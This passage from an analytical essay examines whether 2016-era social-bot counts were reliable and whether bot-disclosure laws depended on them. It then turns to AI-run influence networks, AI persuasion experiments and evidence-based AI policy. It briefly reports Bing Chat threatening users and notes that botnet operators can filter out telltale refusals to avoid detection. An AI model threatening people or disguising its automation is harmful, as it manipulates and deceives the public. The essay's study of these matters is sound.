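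| Dunn and colleagues | Botometer | Overstate exposure, which was low anyway |
| González-Bailón and De Domenico | Own classifier | Blur the difference between bots and ordinary users |

### Russian accounts, opinions and votes

To find out whether posts changed anyone's mind, researchers need to know what people thought beforehand. Two teams studying the IRA accounts had that information. They identified the accounts from Twitter's lists, so their results do not depend on bot scores but are only indirect evidence about bots.

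Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, used surveys that asked 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week the same questions in October and November 2017. Twitter's records showed who had interacted with an IRA account, for example by liking its tweets, following it or having a friend who mentioned it. The team compared changes in six measures, including feelings about the other party, opinions on issues and the political accounts people followed, and found no significant effect on any of them.

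This test could have missed quite large effects. Its main comparison had only 44 people who first interacted with an IRA account between the surveys, against 1,106 who did not. By a rough calculation, a comparison of that size reliably detects only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The team then looked at February 2016 to April 2018, when 213 people had interacted with the accounts. It again found no effect, and by the same calculation could have detected effects of about 0.2 standard deviations. But the only outcome it could follow over that period was where people placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. Twitter had also suspended many IRA accounts before the first survey, so the main comparison reveals little about the 2016 election.

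Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues studied the election itself in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). They used surveys of 1,496 Twitter users from April and October 2016 and asked them after the election how they had voted. They also collected the 1.2 billion posts that the accounts these users followed had made in the eight months before the vote, and searched them for posts from IRA accounts. Most of the IRA posts they found were there because ordinary accounts had retweeted them. They counted users as exposed if an IRA post could have appeared in their timeline, since only Twitter could know what people actually looked at.

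The team estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one IRA post, but the posts were a small part of what most people saw. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about 4 a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One percent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian accounts, which works out at more than 100 posts a day each. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, saw about nine times as many as Democrats or independents.

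Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions, their votes, or how far apart they thought the candidates were. For 17 of 18 outcomes on issues and ideology, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That is a loose bound, because in a large experiment they cite, targeted advertisements moved people's positions on issues by about 0.01 standard deviations.

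The estimate for votes is more informative. Exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Even a rise of 0.78 points would probably have been too small to change the election result, because all the respondents were Twitter users, who made up about a fifth of American adults. If 0.78 percent of Twitter users had switched from Clinton to Trump and nobody else had, the national margin would have moved by about 0.3 points, since each switch changes the margin by two votes. To win, Clinton needed Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points, or a state where his lead was even larger.

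This makes it unlikely that IRA posts on Twitter decided the election by persuading people, although the data are observational and the calculation assumes that the effect was spread evenly across states. Neither survey was large enough to study small groups. Some researchers believe the IRA tried to discourage Black Americans from voting, and a modest success in one city would hardly show up in a sample of 1,496 people nationwide. The surveys also did not measure the effects of IRA activity on Facebook or Instagram, or of the hacking of Democrats' emails.

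Some evidence points the other way. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper which found that people tweeted at a different rate and in a different tone after automated IRA accounts contacted them. The working paper presents this as a correlation, and a change in how people tweet does not show that their votes changed.

### Journalists, trending lists and apparent popularity

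Bot researchers reasonably reply to these null results that bots may work indirectly. They may get a topic onto Twitter's trending list, where journalists notice it, or make an opinion seem more popular than it is. Shao and colleagues suggested that bots shared articles early and mentioned famous users for this reason. A survey of ordinary users would mostly miss such effects, and Bail and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether Russian accounts had influenced the media or the candidates.

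The clearest examples of false accounts misleading journalists involve accounts run by people, not bots. News organisations quoted "Jenn Abrams", the invented Trump supporter, as though she were an ordinary American. This shows that reporters could mistake a false account for public opinion, but it doesn't show how much the coverage changed or that a bot could have done the same. González-Bailón and De Domenico thought bots might be more successful at capturing hashtags or manipulating Twitter's ranking of posts, but did not test this.

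The evidence on apparent popularity is somewhat better. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires* summarises a study by Silva and Proksch of how European politicians' follower counts changed when Twitter stopped including suspicious accounts in July 2018. Radical-right politicians lost the most followers, so their popularity had been somewhat exaggerated, though not necessarily by bots. This does not show whether the extra followers brought these politicians more press coverage or votes.

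*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports a field experiment on how other people's visible opinions affect social media users. The researchers paid to show posts to about a million users, some with two comments already underneath, and hid new comments so that users could not influence one another. Comments raised the share of users who clicked to expand a post from 0.25 to 0.30 percent, an increase of a fifth but only one extra click for every 2,000 people. A few accounts can evidently affect how people respond to a post, and it would presumably not matter whether a person or a program ran them, as long as readers took them for people. The experiment measured clicks, which are much easier to change than opinions.

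### Newer tests with bots

Researchers who run the bots themselves do not have to detect them. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave symbolic awards to Reddit users. Some awards came from accounts that looked human and others from accounts that looked like bots. Each came with a message that praised the user's logic, sensitivity or integrity, or explained that the award was assigned by lottery. The awards did not make people more active or give their posts more impact, and lottery awards from bots could reduce both. However, the awards did encourage users to talk to one another directly.

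This is good evidence that not every small push from a bot changes behaviour, but an award is a mild push, and the experiment did not try to change political views. Oda and colleagues cautioned that users might be less resistant to schemes that simulate human conversation, and language models now make such schemes cheap to run.

Studies of activists do suggest that bots affect people. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) compared Twitter users who had interacted with bots with similar users who had not. The first group later posted in a more negative tone but remained as engaged in the cause. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) argues that bots also weaken the ties among activists. Even with matching, people who answer a bot during a heated argument may already have been in a worse mood than those who don't. Researchers must also decide which accounts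 are bots, so these comparisons can repeat the older studies' errors in identifying them.

Russian and other state campaigns have moved beyond automated retweets, and their effects remain in dispute. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of how TikTok affects Americans' views of China, cites both the null result of Eady and colleagues and a randomised experiment in which TikTok influencers substantially affected attitudes towards American politics. People may be easier to persuade when they choose to watch someone regularly than when a stranger's post appears in their timeline, but this is only a guess because the two cited studies measured very different things.

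Eady and colleagues raised the possibility that the Russian campaign had its greatest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, and so leading them to doubt that the 2016 election was legitimate. They did not test this, but if it is true, exaggerated claims about Russian accounts would have helped the campaign, and exaggerated claims about bots could have too.

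## Whether the laws depended on the bot counts

The best-known bot counts were unreliable, and could have been too low as well as too high, but their unreliability alone does not show that the laws were premature and unjustified. That charge also assumes that lawmakers acted because of the counts, which is only partly true, and that they had no other good reason to act, which is its weakest assumption.

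### What moved the lawmakers

The charge that the laws depended on the bot counts fits California best. Senate staff included the 48 million bots and the five-to-one ratio in their official analyses, and these figures made the problem look vast and urgent. Lawyers then repeated the figures. *No Bots About It*, a note on SB 1001 from the law firm Steptoe, presented the 48 million as a finding of the 2017 study, whose own count was far lower.

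Hertzberg had other reasons too. Capitol Weekly reported that he testified in April 2018 about companies that celebrities hired to build up their accounts, as well as about bots in elections. According to Techdirt, fake accounts had also berated him over a bail reform bill, though he didn't explain how he told bots from real opponents.

The evidence about Devumi's followers and the Internet Research Agency came from journalists, prosecutors and company records, not from a bot detector. Eaves cited both kinds of evidence in adjoining sentences, giving the 3.8 million election tweets that a detector had attributed to bots and the 2,752 Russian accounts that Twitter had reported to a Senate committee.

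Outside California, the laws mostly did not depend on the bot counts. The German states justified their labelling duty by what bots could do, and the EU's AI Act rests on the risk that AI systems will deceive people. The counts probably made bots a higher political priority, but nobody can know whether Hertzberg's bill in California would have passed without them.

### A reason that needs no count

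Hertzberg also defended his bill by arguing, in a statement that Steptoe quotes, that if bots identify themselves, users "can at least be aware of who they are interacting with". This argument does not depend on the number of bots, because a bot that poses as a satisfied customer misleads its reader whether Twitter has a thousand other bots or 48 million.

US consumer law already requires influencers to disclose when a company pays them, regardless of what share of posts are advertisements. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) compared bot disclosure with this rule.

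*Amplify the Party, Suppress the Opposition* (Woolley and Monaco, 2020) describes images that circulated on Twitter before the 2016 vote and told Democrats they could vote by text message, which no state allows. Many imitated the Clinton campaign's own material, and some were in Spanish. Accounts that looked like bots helped to spread them. California's final law fits such bots well, because their owners hide the automation to deceive voters about the content. But the same image does as much harm when a person posts it, and the bot law would not apply.

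Lamo and Calo, both at the University of Washington, pointed out that many harms of political bots come from their numbers. Even with a label on each account, bots can pad a politician's following, push a topic onto the trending list or flood a hashtag with nonsense. The counts were therefore evidence mainly of harms that disclosure hardly reduces. Disclosure works best when one account is deceiving one person, and lawmakers don't need a count to object to that.

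### Bot rules and free speech

Lamo and Calo did not dispute the counts. They repeated Oxford's ratios of pro-Trump to pro-Clinton bot activity as findings, and they agreed that bots caused significant harm. They objected to requiring every bot to disclose itself, for reasons that would hold even if the counts were right.

Such a rule would restrict some speech for no good purpose. @MagicRealismBot posted ideas for magical realist stories, and part of its appeal was that readers might wonder whether a person wrote them. A compulsory label would spoil that effect, and Lamo and Calo could think of no government interest that would justify requiring one. Jeremy Gillula of EFF told Techdirt that Hertzberg's original bill would have made chatbots like Olivia Taters illegal for lacking a label.

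Enforcement could also expose anonymous people. Lamo and Calo imagine a Twitter account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of local politicians:

1. A politician running for re-election suspects that the account is a bot and complains to a prosecutor.
2. The prosecutor can investigate only by finding out who is behind the account.
3. If a person is behind it, that person has to come forward to prove it, and so loses their anonymity.

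American courts strongly protect anonymous political speech. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that required campaign leaflets to carry the name and address of whoever issued them. A platform could certify that an account was human without naming its owner, but a prosecutor would not have to accept the certificate. Later checks of flagged accounts strengthen the objection that bot laws could threaten anonymous speech, because they found that people were often mistaken for bots.

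Lamo and Calo's third worry is that once every bot carries a label, platforms can easily block them all, and so can foreign governments that dislike what some bots say.

Defenders of the California bill answered that these problems called for better drafting. Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, described himself as someone who reads the First Amendment literally when it comes to speech by artificial intelligence, a view that would usually count against bot laws. He conceded that some versions of the bill might be unconstitutional, but rejected the idea that any law on bot speech must be. According to CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead In California Legislature, But Not Without Opposition* (2018), Hertzberg set up a bot, @Bot_Hertzberg, that identified itself as automated and posted arguments for the bill.

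The two sides were closer than this suggests. Lamo and Calo thought narrow disclosure rules for marketing or electioneering could be constitutional, and they wrote in a BuzzFeed News essay that they were "not against intervention, including by government". They wanted lawmakers to use existing law first, regulate particular kinds of bot to address stated harms, and give people accused of being bots a way to prove they are human without revealing their identity.

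California's final law addresses much of this criticism. It covers only deception aimed at a sale or a vote, so it doesn't restrict an artist's bot. It gives an accused person no way to stay anonymous, but that danger remains hypothetical because no state enforcement of the law seems to be widely known.

The law's narrow scope also makes it harder to defend in court, because courts are more lenient towards rules that apply regardless of subject, and this one covers only sales and votes. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, therefore suggests widening the commercial part of the law so that it would not appear to target politics. If a court reviewed the law, California would have to show a real interest in regulating bots, and the records of the Russian operation would be much better evidence of that interest than the estimate of 48 million bots.

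The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* argues that imprecise labelling laws may silence the people they should protect and won't help platforms find malicious bots any faster.

### Hamilton 68

The alarm did harm even where no law followed. Many stories about "Russian bots" relied on Hamilton 68, a public dashboard opened in August 2017 by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund. It displayed the most popular topics and links among about 600 Twitter accounts that its makers connected to Russian influence and whose names they kept secret.

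Twitter worked out the list from the dashboard's requests to its API. The journalist Matt Taibbi reported the company's findings in *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (Racket News, 2023), after Musk gave him access to internal emails. Only 36 of the 644 accounts had registered in Russia, and many of those had ties to RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Most of the others belonged to real people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Between a fifth and a third were spammy or nearly inactive. One email described the accounts as "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots".

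Yoel Roth wanted to threaten to publish the list, but colleagues urged caution. Twitter's spokespeople privately warned reporters off the story, with little success. Racket News reports that the company also tried to warn Senator Feinstein, who introduced the federal bot bill that June.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard* counters that the team had stated that the list mixed bots, trolls and real users, many of them outside Russia, and had repeatedly corrected journalists who wrote otherwise. The fact sheet also defends the team's most disputed finding, that Russian accounts had joined the #ReleaseTheMemo campaign to publish a Republican memo about the FBI. Twitter later released data showing more than 5,000 uses of the hashtag by accounts it had tied to foreign operations. The Alliance had said at the time that such accounts were probably a tiny part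 of the campaign.

Taibbi goes beyond his evidence in calling the dashboard a fraud, because the published method disclosed the mixture. Registration in Russia is also a weak test, since operators can disguise their location. But the makers bear some of the blame. Covucci recalls in *Why there's an uproar over 'Russian' tracking board Hamilton 68* that they launched it with "very high confidence" that the accounts were spreading Russian disinformation, yet the Alliance admits that nobody reviewed every account. Reporters could not check the accounts either, because the names were secret.

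Clint Watts, one of the founders of the Hamilton 68 dashboard, soon had doubts. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fox Fellow Clint Watts Quoted in the Nation* (2018) repeats his remark to BuzzFeed that he was not "convinced on this bot thing". The Alliance closed the dashboard in December 2018. By then the dashboard's list had probably reached the California debate. In a report on the state Senate's vote, Government Technology wrote that 600 bots linked to Russian accounts had spread misinformation after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. That number matches the size of the Hamilton 68 list, which consisted largely of accounts run by people.

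### Mistaking people for bots

The people on the list included a lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution and a retired man in Florida, who asked Taibbi how he could be a Russian bot. Others had their opinions dismissed as a group. After Senator Al Franken resigned over allegations of sexual misconduct, Newsweek and Raw Story suggested that bots had helped force him out. The Stranger's *Newsweek, Ijeoma Oluo, and the Overhyping of Twitter Bots* points out how little evidence the two outlets had. A former White House lawyer nevertheless wrote that "the senate got played", and thousands of people retweeted him.

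Kazemi (2019), an artist who makes bots, describes a similar episode in Portland, Oregon, in *The bot scare*. A local newspaper used a tool of doubtful accuracy and reported that 63 percent of the governor's Twitter followers were fake. The mayor then asked the US Justice Department to investigate foreign interference in city politics. Kazemi ran the newspaper's own account through the same tool, which rated 42 percent of its followers as fake.

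Ordinary users adopted the word as well. *You are a Bot!* collected English-language Twitter replies containing "bot" and used a language model to identify those that accused someone of being one. Such accusations made up 17.4 percent of these replies in an average year before 2017 and 46.3 percent since. In the early years, the words used most similarly to "bot" included "software" and "script", and people often accused accounts that repeated themselves, such as automated customer service accounts. From 2017, the closest words were "troll" and "idiot". The change coincided with the alarm, but that doesn't prove news coverage caused it, because American politics also became more hostile.

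Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to see political opponents as bots. For *Disagree?* (2021), they showed 151 people 24 invented Twitter profiles, some Republican and some Democratic, which ranged from clearly human to clearly automated. Participants could generally tell the two kinds apart. Wischnewski (2022), in *Misinformation on social media*, reports that political disagreement made no significant difference to the ratings across the whole group, but younger people who used social media more and had come across bots before rated opponents as more bot-like. The researchers thought these users might be calling accounts bots as an insult without believing it.

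The university's press release did not mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. Vierjahn (2021), in *Don't Agree?*, wrote simply that supporters of one party tended to be suspicious of the other's content. Later work makes this broader claim more plausible. In a second experiment by Wischnewski's team, 223 Twitter users rated accounts that shared their politics as more human. Lüders, Reiss and colleagues (2025), in *Not our kind of crowd!*, found the same kind of bias in an experiment with 619 people. In a survey of 452 others, users tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents.

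### The same laws at 0.5 and 15 percent

Some of the laws' provisions make sense whether bots made up 0.5 or 15 percent of active accounts in 2018, while others make sense only at the higher figure.

| Provision | Bots are 0.5% of accounts | Bots are 15% of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| California's ban on hiding a bot to deceive buyers or voters | Makes sense, since it targets deceivers | Makes sense |
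| The AI Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | Makes sense, since providers know what they sell | Makes sense |
| Germany's label for automated posts on personal-looking accounts | Defensible, but a broad burden for a small benefit | Easier to defend |
| Feinstein's ban on campaign bots, honest ones included | Hard to justify | Arguable |
| A duty on platforms to find bots and label or remove them | Would mostly affect people | Arguable, with many mistakes |

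The last row depends most on how common bots are. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 accounts with a method that catches 89 percent of bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of people. If 15 percent of the accounts are bots, it flags 13,350 bots and 4,250 people, so about a quarter of the flagged accounts belong to people. If 0.5 percent are bots, it flags 445 bots and 4,975 people, so 92 percent belong to people. Even if private sign-in data cut the share of people wrongly flagged to 0.5 percent, about half of the flagged accounts in the second case would belong to people.

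Early drafts of California's bill would have required platforms to act on users' reports of bots instead of checking every account. Reports could help if users recognised bots well, but the experiments suggest that many would have reported their political opponents, as EFF had warned. After critics objected that this duty would burden websites and silence real people, legislators removed it before passing the bill. It was the provision that depended most on the high bot counts.

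Bots could have done harm even if they made up a small share of accounts. The accounts that Oxford called highly automated were a tiny minority in its election data, yet they wrote nearly a fifth of the tweets. The share of accounts that are bots is therefore the wrong figure for judging whether a few operators can drown out everyone else. Twitter's February 2018 rule against posting the same text from several accounts addresses that problem directly and does not depend on an estimate of how many bots there are.

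## AI-run accounts since 2023 and how well they have been measured

Most political bots of 2016 could do little more than retweet, follow or repeat human-written text. The army of chatbots that Markoff described in the New York Times that year became plausible only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because anyone could then have a language model write varied posts and answer strangers. The alarm of 2016 may therefore have been premature as well as based on poor measurements. Researchers have since documented several AI-run networks and have better evidence about persuasion than anyone had in 2016, but they still don't know how common such accounts are.

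### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described an early network of this kind on Twitter. They found it because its careless operator let some bots tweet ChatGPT's refusals, which contain stock phrases such as "as an AI language model". Their search for that phrase found 9,112 accounts that had used it between October 2022 and April 2023.

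The phrase alone was weak evidence that an account was automated. When Yang and Menczer checked 100 of the accounts by hand, 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But several of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and found strong signs that a single operator ran them. The accounts followed one another in a dense cluster and used selfies taken from other sites. The three websites were registered within two days of each other, and all of them urged visitors to install suspicious software. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency and averaged only 74 followers.

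Botometer gave nearly all of them scores typical of people. Its developers had trained the version in use before ChatGPT existed.

Yang and Menczer then tried a program that OpenAI had built to recognise AI-written text. They chose the threshold that best separated the 1,140 bots from 1,140 human accounts, and applied it to 1,986 random Twitter accounts. The program flagged 815 of them, or 41 percent. But when the pair read the 250 accounts with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. Many of the 250 had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the program gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen". The pair concluded that it was too early to rely on such a tool.

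The famous counts of 2016 and 2017 lacked such a check. The pair also called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg", because they expected other operators to be more careful. This guess is reasonable, but their data couldn't test it.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of detection by running the accounts themselves. From November 2024 to March 2025 they posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum of almost four million users who present an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes the procedure:

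1. A program picked new posts that the models could answer without recent news.
2. It assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply: a generic one, one tailored to the author, or one by a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.
3. For tailored replies, another model guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
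4. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and a further model chose the best by comparing them in pairs.
5. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and an account posted it, usually about 15 minutes later.

The tailored replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time, the generic ones 17 percent and those of the specially trained model 9 percent, compared with about 3 percent for comments by people. According to the team, users never said they suspected that AI had written the replies.

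The team knew exactly which accounts used AI, and random assignment makes its comparison of the three methods reliable. The comparison with people is less reliable. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it dropped those that were later deleted. It also compared the best of 16 candidate replies with every direct reply from people, however hasty. A delta shows that somebody acknowledged a good argument, not that the new opinion lasted. People who post in this forum have also asked to be challenged.

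The users had not agreed to the experiment. After the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025, the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers decided not to publish their results, according to a university statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Other academics are therefore unlikely to repeat the experiment, although propagandists could run similar accounts without ethical approval.

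### Company reports and estimates of AI text

AI companies can see what their customers ask for, which no bot detector can. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported in April 2025 that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 invented personas on Facebook and X for paying clients. Claude wrote comments and decided whether a persona should like, share or ignore a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. In June 2025, OpenAI described a network, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts and then the replies to them, so that each post seemed to have started a discussion. The network attracted little attention from real people.

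These reports are good evidence that such operations exist. But each company sees only its own customers, chooses which cases to publish, and withholds the logs that outsiders would need to check its findings. Operators who run freely downloadable models on private machines do not appear in these reports. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) still wrote only that covert operations "reportedly" use AI for two-way conversations with the public.

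Estimates of how much AI text is online have improved more. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a margin of less than one percentage point. The team corrected for its detector's false positives and missed cases, and for a sample that did not match the web as a whole. It also checked its estimates for the years before late 2022, when almost no web pages should contain such text. The corrected estimates for those years are low, while the uncorrected ones are substantially higher. Nobody could run that test on the 2016 bot counts, because there was no earlier period when Twitter was known to be free of bots.

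However, counting AI-written pages doesn't show how many accounts AI runs, and a person who uses ChatGPT to tidy up a paragraph is not a bot. The figures for social media are older and rougher. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, cites an earlier estimate that AI wrote about 2.5 percent of 982,000 posts from January 2022 to July 2024. Nearly a year of that period came before ChatGPT's release, so the share was probably higher by the end. But if the detector wrongly flagged 2 percent of human-written posts, those errors would account for most of the 2.5 percent.

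### The warning about swarms

In 2026 the journal Science published a warning by 22 researchers, among them Menczer of the Botometer team. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, as an earlier version is titled, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories,
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content,
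- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond,
- need very little human supervision, and
- can operate on several platforms.

They describe the resulting harms as "conditional claims that may materialize". A single operator might run thousands of personas, test millions of variations of a message, and make an opinion seem popular in largely separate communities. Swarms might harass politicians and journalists until they withdraw from public life. In the extreme case, spreading doubt about election authorities might make postponing a vote acceptable.

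The article describes more modest developments as already observed. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory settings. The pro-Russian "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human readers, apparently so that AI companies' programs will collect them as training data. None of these is a swarm by the article's definition. Anthropic's case comes closer, since one model coordinated many personas, but people still ran the operation as a business for clients.

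Schroeder and colleagues treat the Russian campaign of 2016, which had no measurable effect on opinions, as a sign of how limited operations were when people ran them, and they expect AI to remove those limits. That follows if the campaign failed because too few people saw it. But if it failed because most of those who saw it were already strong Republicans, or because stray posts rarely change minds, a thousand times as many posts might achieve little more. Eady and colleagues' data fit either explanation.

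### Persuasion in a chat and in a feed

Evidence that AI can change political opinions is now much stronger than it was in 2016. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, covers more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with no persuasion, a chat with GPT-4o, averaging about nine minutes, moved their ratings by about 9 points. A 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.1 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the chat's effect remained.

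The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, whether or not those claims were true. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point. When every setting was tuned for persuasion, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's support for candidates. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects were around 10 points. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect lasted for some weeks.

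The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for longer. Its AI models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, but when the team recontacted 2,782 participants a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Participants in a paid survey have agreed to receive the message, so these experiments mainly measure the second step. On social media, most people scroll past. If a post moved its readers as much as the 200-word message did, but only one in twenty of the people who could see it read it through, the average effect would be 0.3 points, and about 0.1 a month later if it faded as the effect of the chats did.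 A bot could post repeatedly, but the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated posts add up.

In the 2026 study, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words at a human typing speed, which is much closer to an exchange on X, its advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared.

Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that an AI would try to persuade them, which is one reason not to assume the same effect in real politics, according to Nature Asia (2025). Disguised accounts give no such notice, but this may matter less than expected, since labelling a message as AI-written has not been found to make it less persuasive. The Zurich experiment tested disguised accounts on real users, but in a forum where people had come to argue.

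### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information, including AI-generated content, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That month, Democrats in New Hampshire received a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's primary.

Counts of AI-generated content from the 2024 elections were small. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found 27 pieces that had gone viral during the British, French and European elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 election deepfakes from a list kept by the magazine WIRED. They concluded that half were not meant to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content accounted for less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had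 rated around the year's major elections.

A count of known deepfakes leaves out those that nobody recognised and those that circulated in private messages, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure. Still, a viral video is easier to count than a disguised account, because fact-checkers can examine it and publish their reasons. Forecasts that deepfakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections look wrong. Their apparent failure is weak evidence about later elections, because the tools have become cheaper and better.

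### The evidence compared with that of 2016

| | 2016–2018 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How investigators identified accounts | Posting volume or a bot score | Accidental refusals, companies' records, or accounts they ran themselves |
| Evidence that software was at work | Strong for a few accounts, weak for most of those counted | Strong for the networks described |
| Share of accounts | Many estimates, with unknown error rates | No established estimate for AI-run accounts |
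| Correction for detector errors | None in the best-known counts | Done for web pages |
| Effect on opinions | Almost untested when the alarm began | Large randomised experiments, but mostly in paid chats |
| Chance for outsiders to check | Open data, but few published lists | The fox8 accounts are public, company logs are not |

The newer evidence is better on most of these points, though partly because researchers have attempted less. Yang and Menczer described one network and declined to estimate how many others existed, while researchers in 2016 went straight to estimating the percentage of bots. But outsiders could check one another's work more easily then, before X ended free access to its data.

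The 2016 claims about the number of bots were wrong, or at least unsupported, and the arrival of AI-run accounts doesn't change that. The fox8 botnet, built in 2023, is not evidence that the accounts Botometer flagged in 2016 were bots. But the warnings about what bots could do were early, because software that poses as a person, answers strangers and argues well was mostly a fear in 2016 and is now an ordinary product.

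Language models also make a low bot count harder to trust, because a bot that writes like a person can fool both the detection software and the people who check its results. Investigators identified fox8 through its refusals and shared links, and an operator can filter out refusals with a simple keyword search.

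## What the episode suggests for judging claims about AI risk

The California legislators who read that Twitter had 48 million bots could act on counts that nobody had checked or wait for better ones, which were never produced. Governments face much the same choice with newer AI systems, and writers on AI policy disagree about whether it is worse to act on unchecked evidence or to wait too long for better evidence.

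### Evidence before strict rules

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers, makes the central claim that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". All 17 also signed an article in Science the next year, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote the 2024 article in order to dispute it in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

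On this view, a ban that would be hard to undo needs stronger evidence than a modest step does. Bommasani's group supported some early action, including incident reporting and monitoring. It also wanted research on the marginal risk of AI, meaning how much AI adds to dangers that exist without it. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further and would keep to existing rules until regulators understand that marginal risk. Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, wrote with Sayash Kapoor that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against.

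The bot case supports much of this, since the heaviest provision in the early California bill, the duty on platforms, was also the one that most needed accurate counts. Asking about marginal risk would also have helped. Automation let Devumi sell followers by the million, which people could not have done by hand, but it added much less to the harm of a single false message about how to vote. That points towards rules against mass fakery and against deceiving voters, with or without software.

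A high standard of evidence only helps if somebody asks how a number was produced. The legislators' staff thought they had evidence, in the form of a university study with a published method, and nobody in Sacramento seems to have asked how its number was produced. Waiting didn't lead to a better number either, because no law required Twitter to share the records needed for one.

### The cost of waiting for proof

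Casper and colleagues think the evidence that policymakers wait for is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a good safety record can be misleading, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

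They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent decades asking for further research. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They add that the 2024 article did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors. This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

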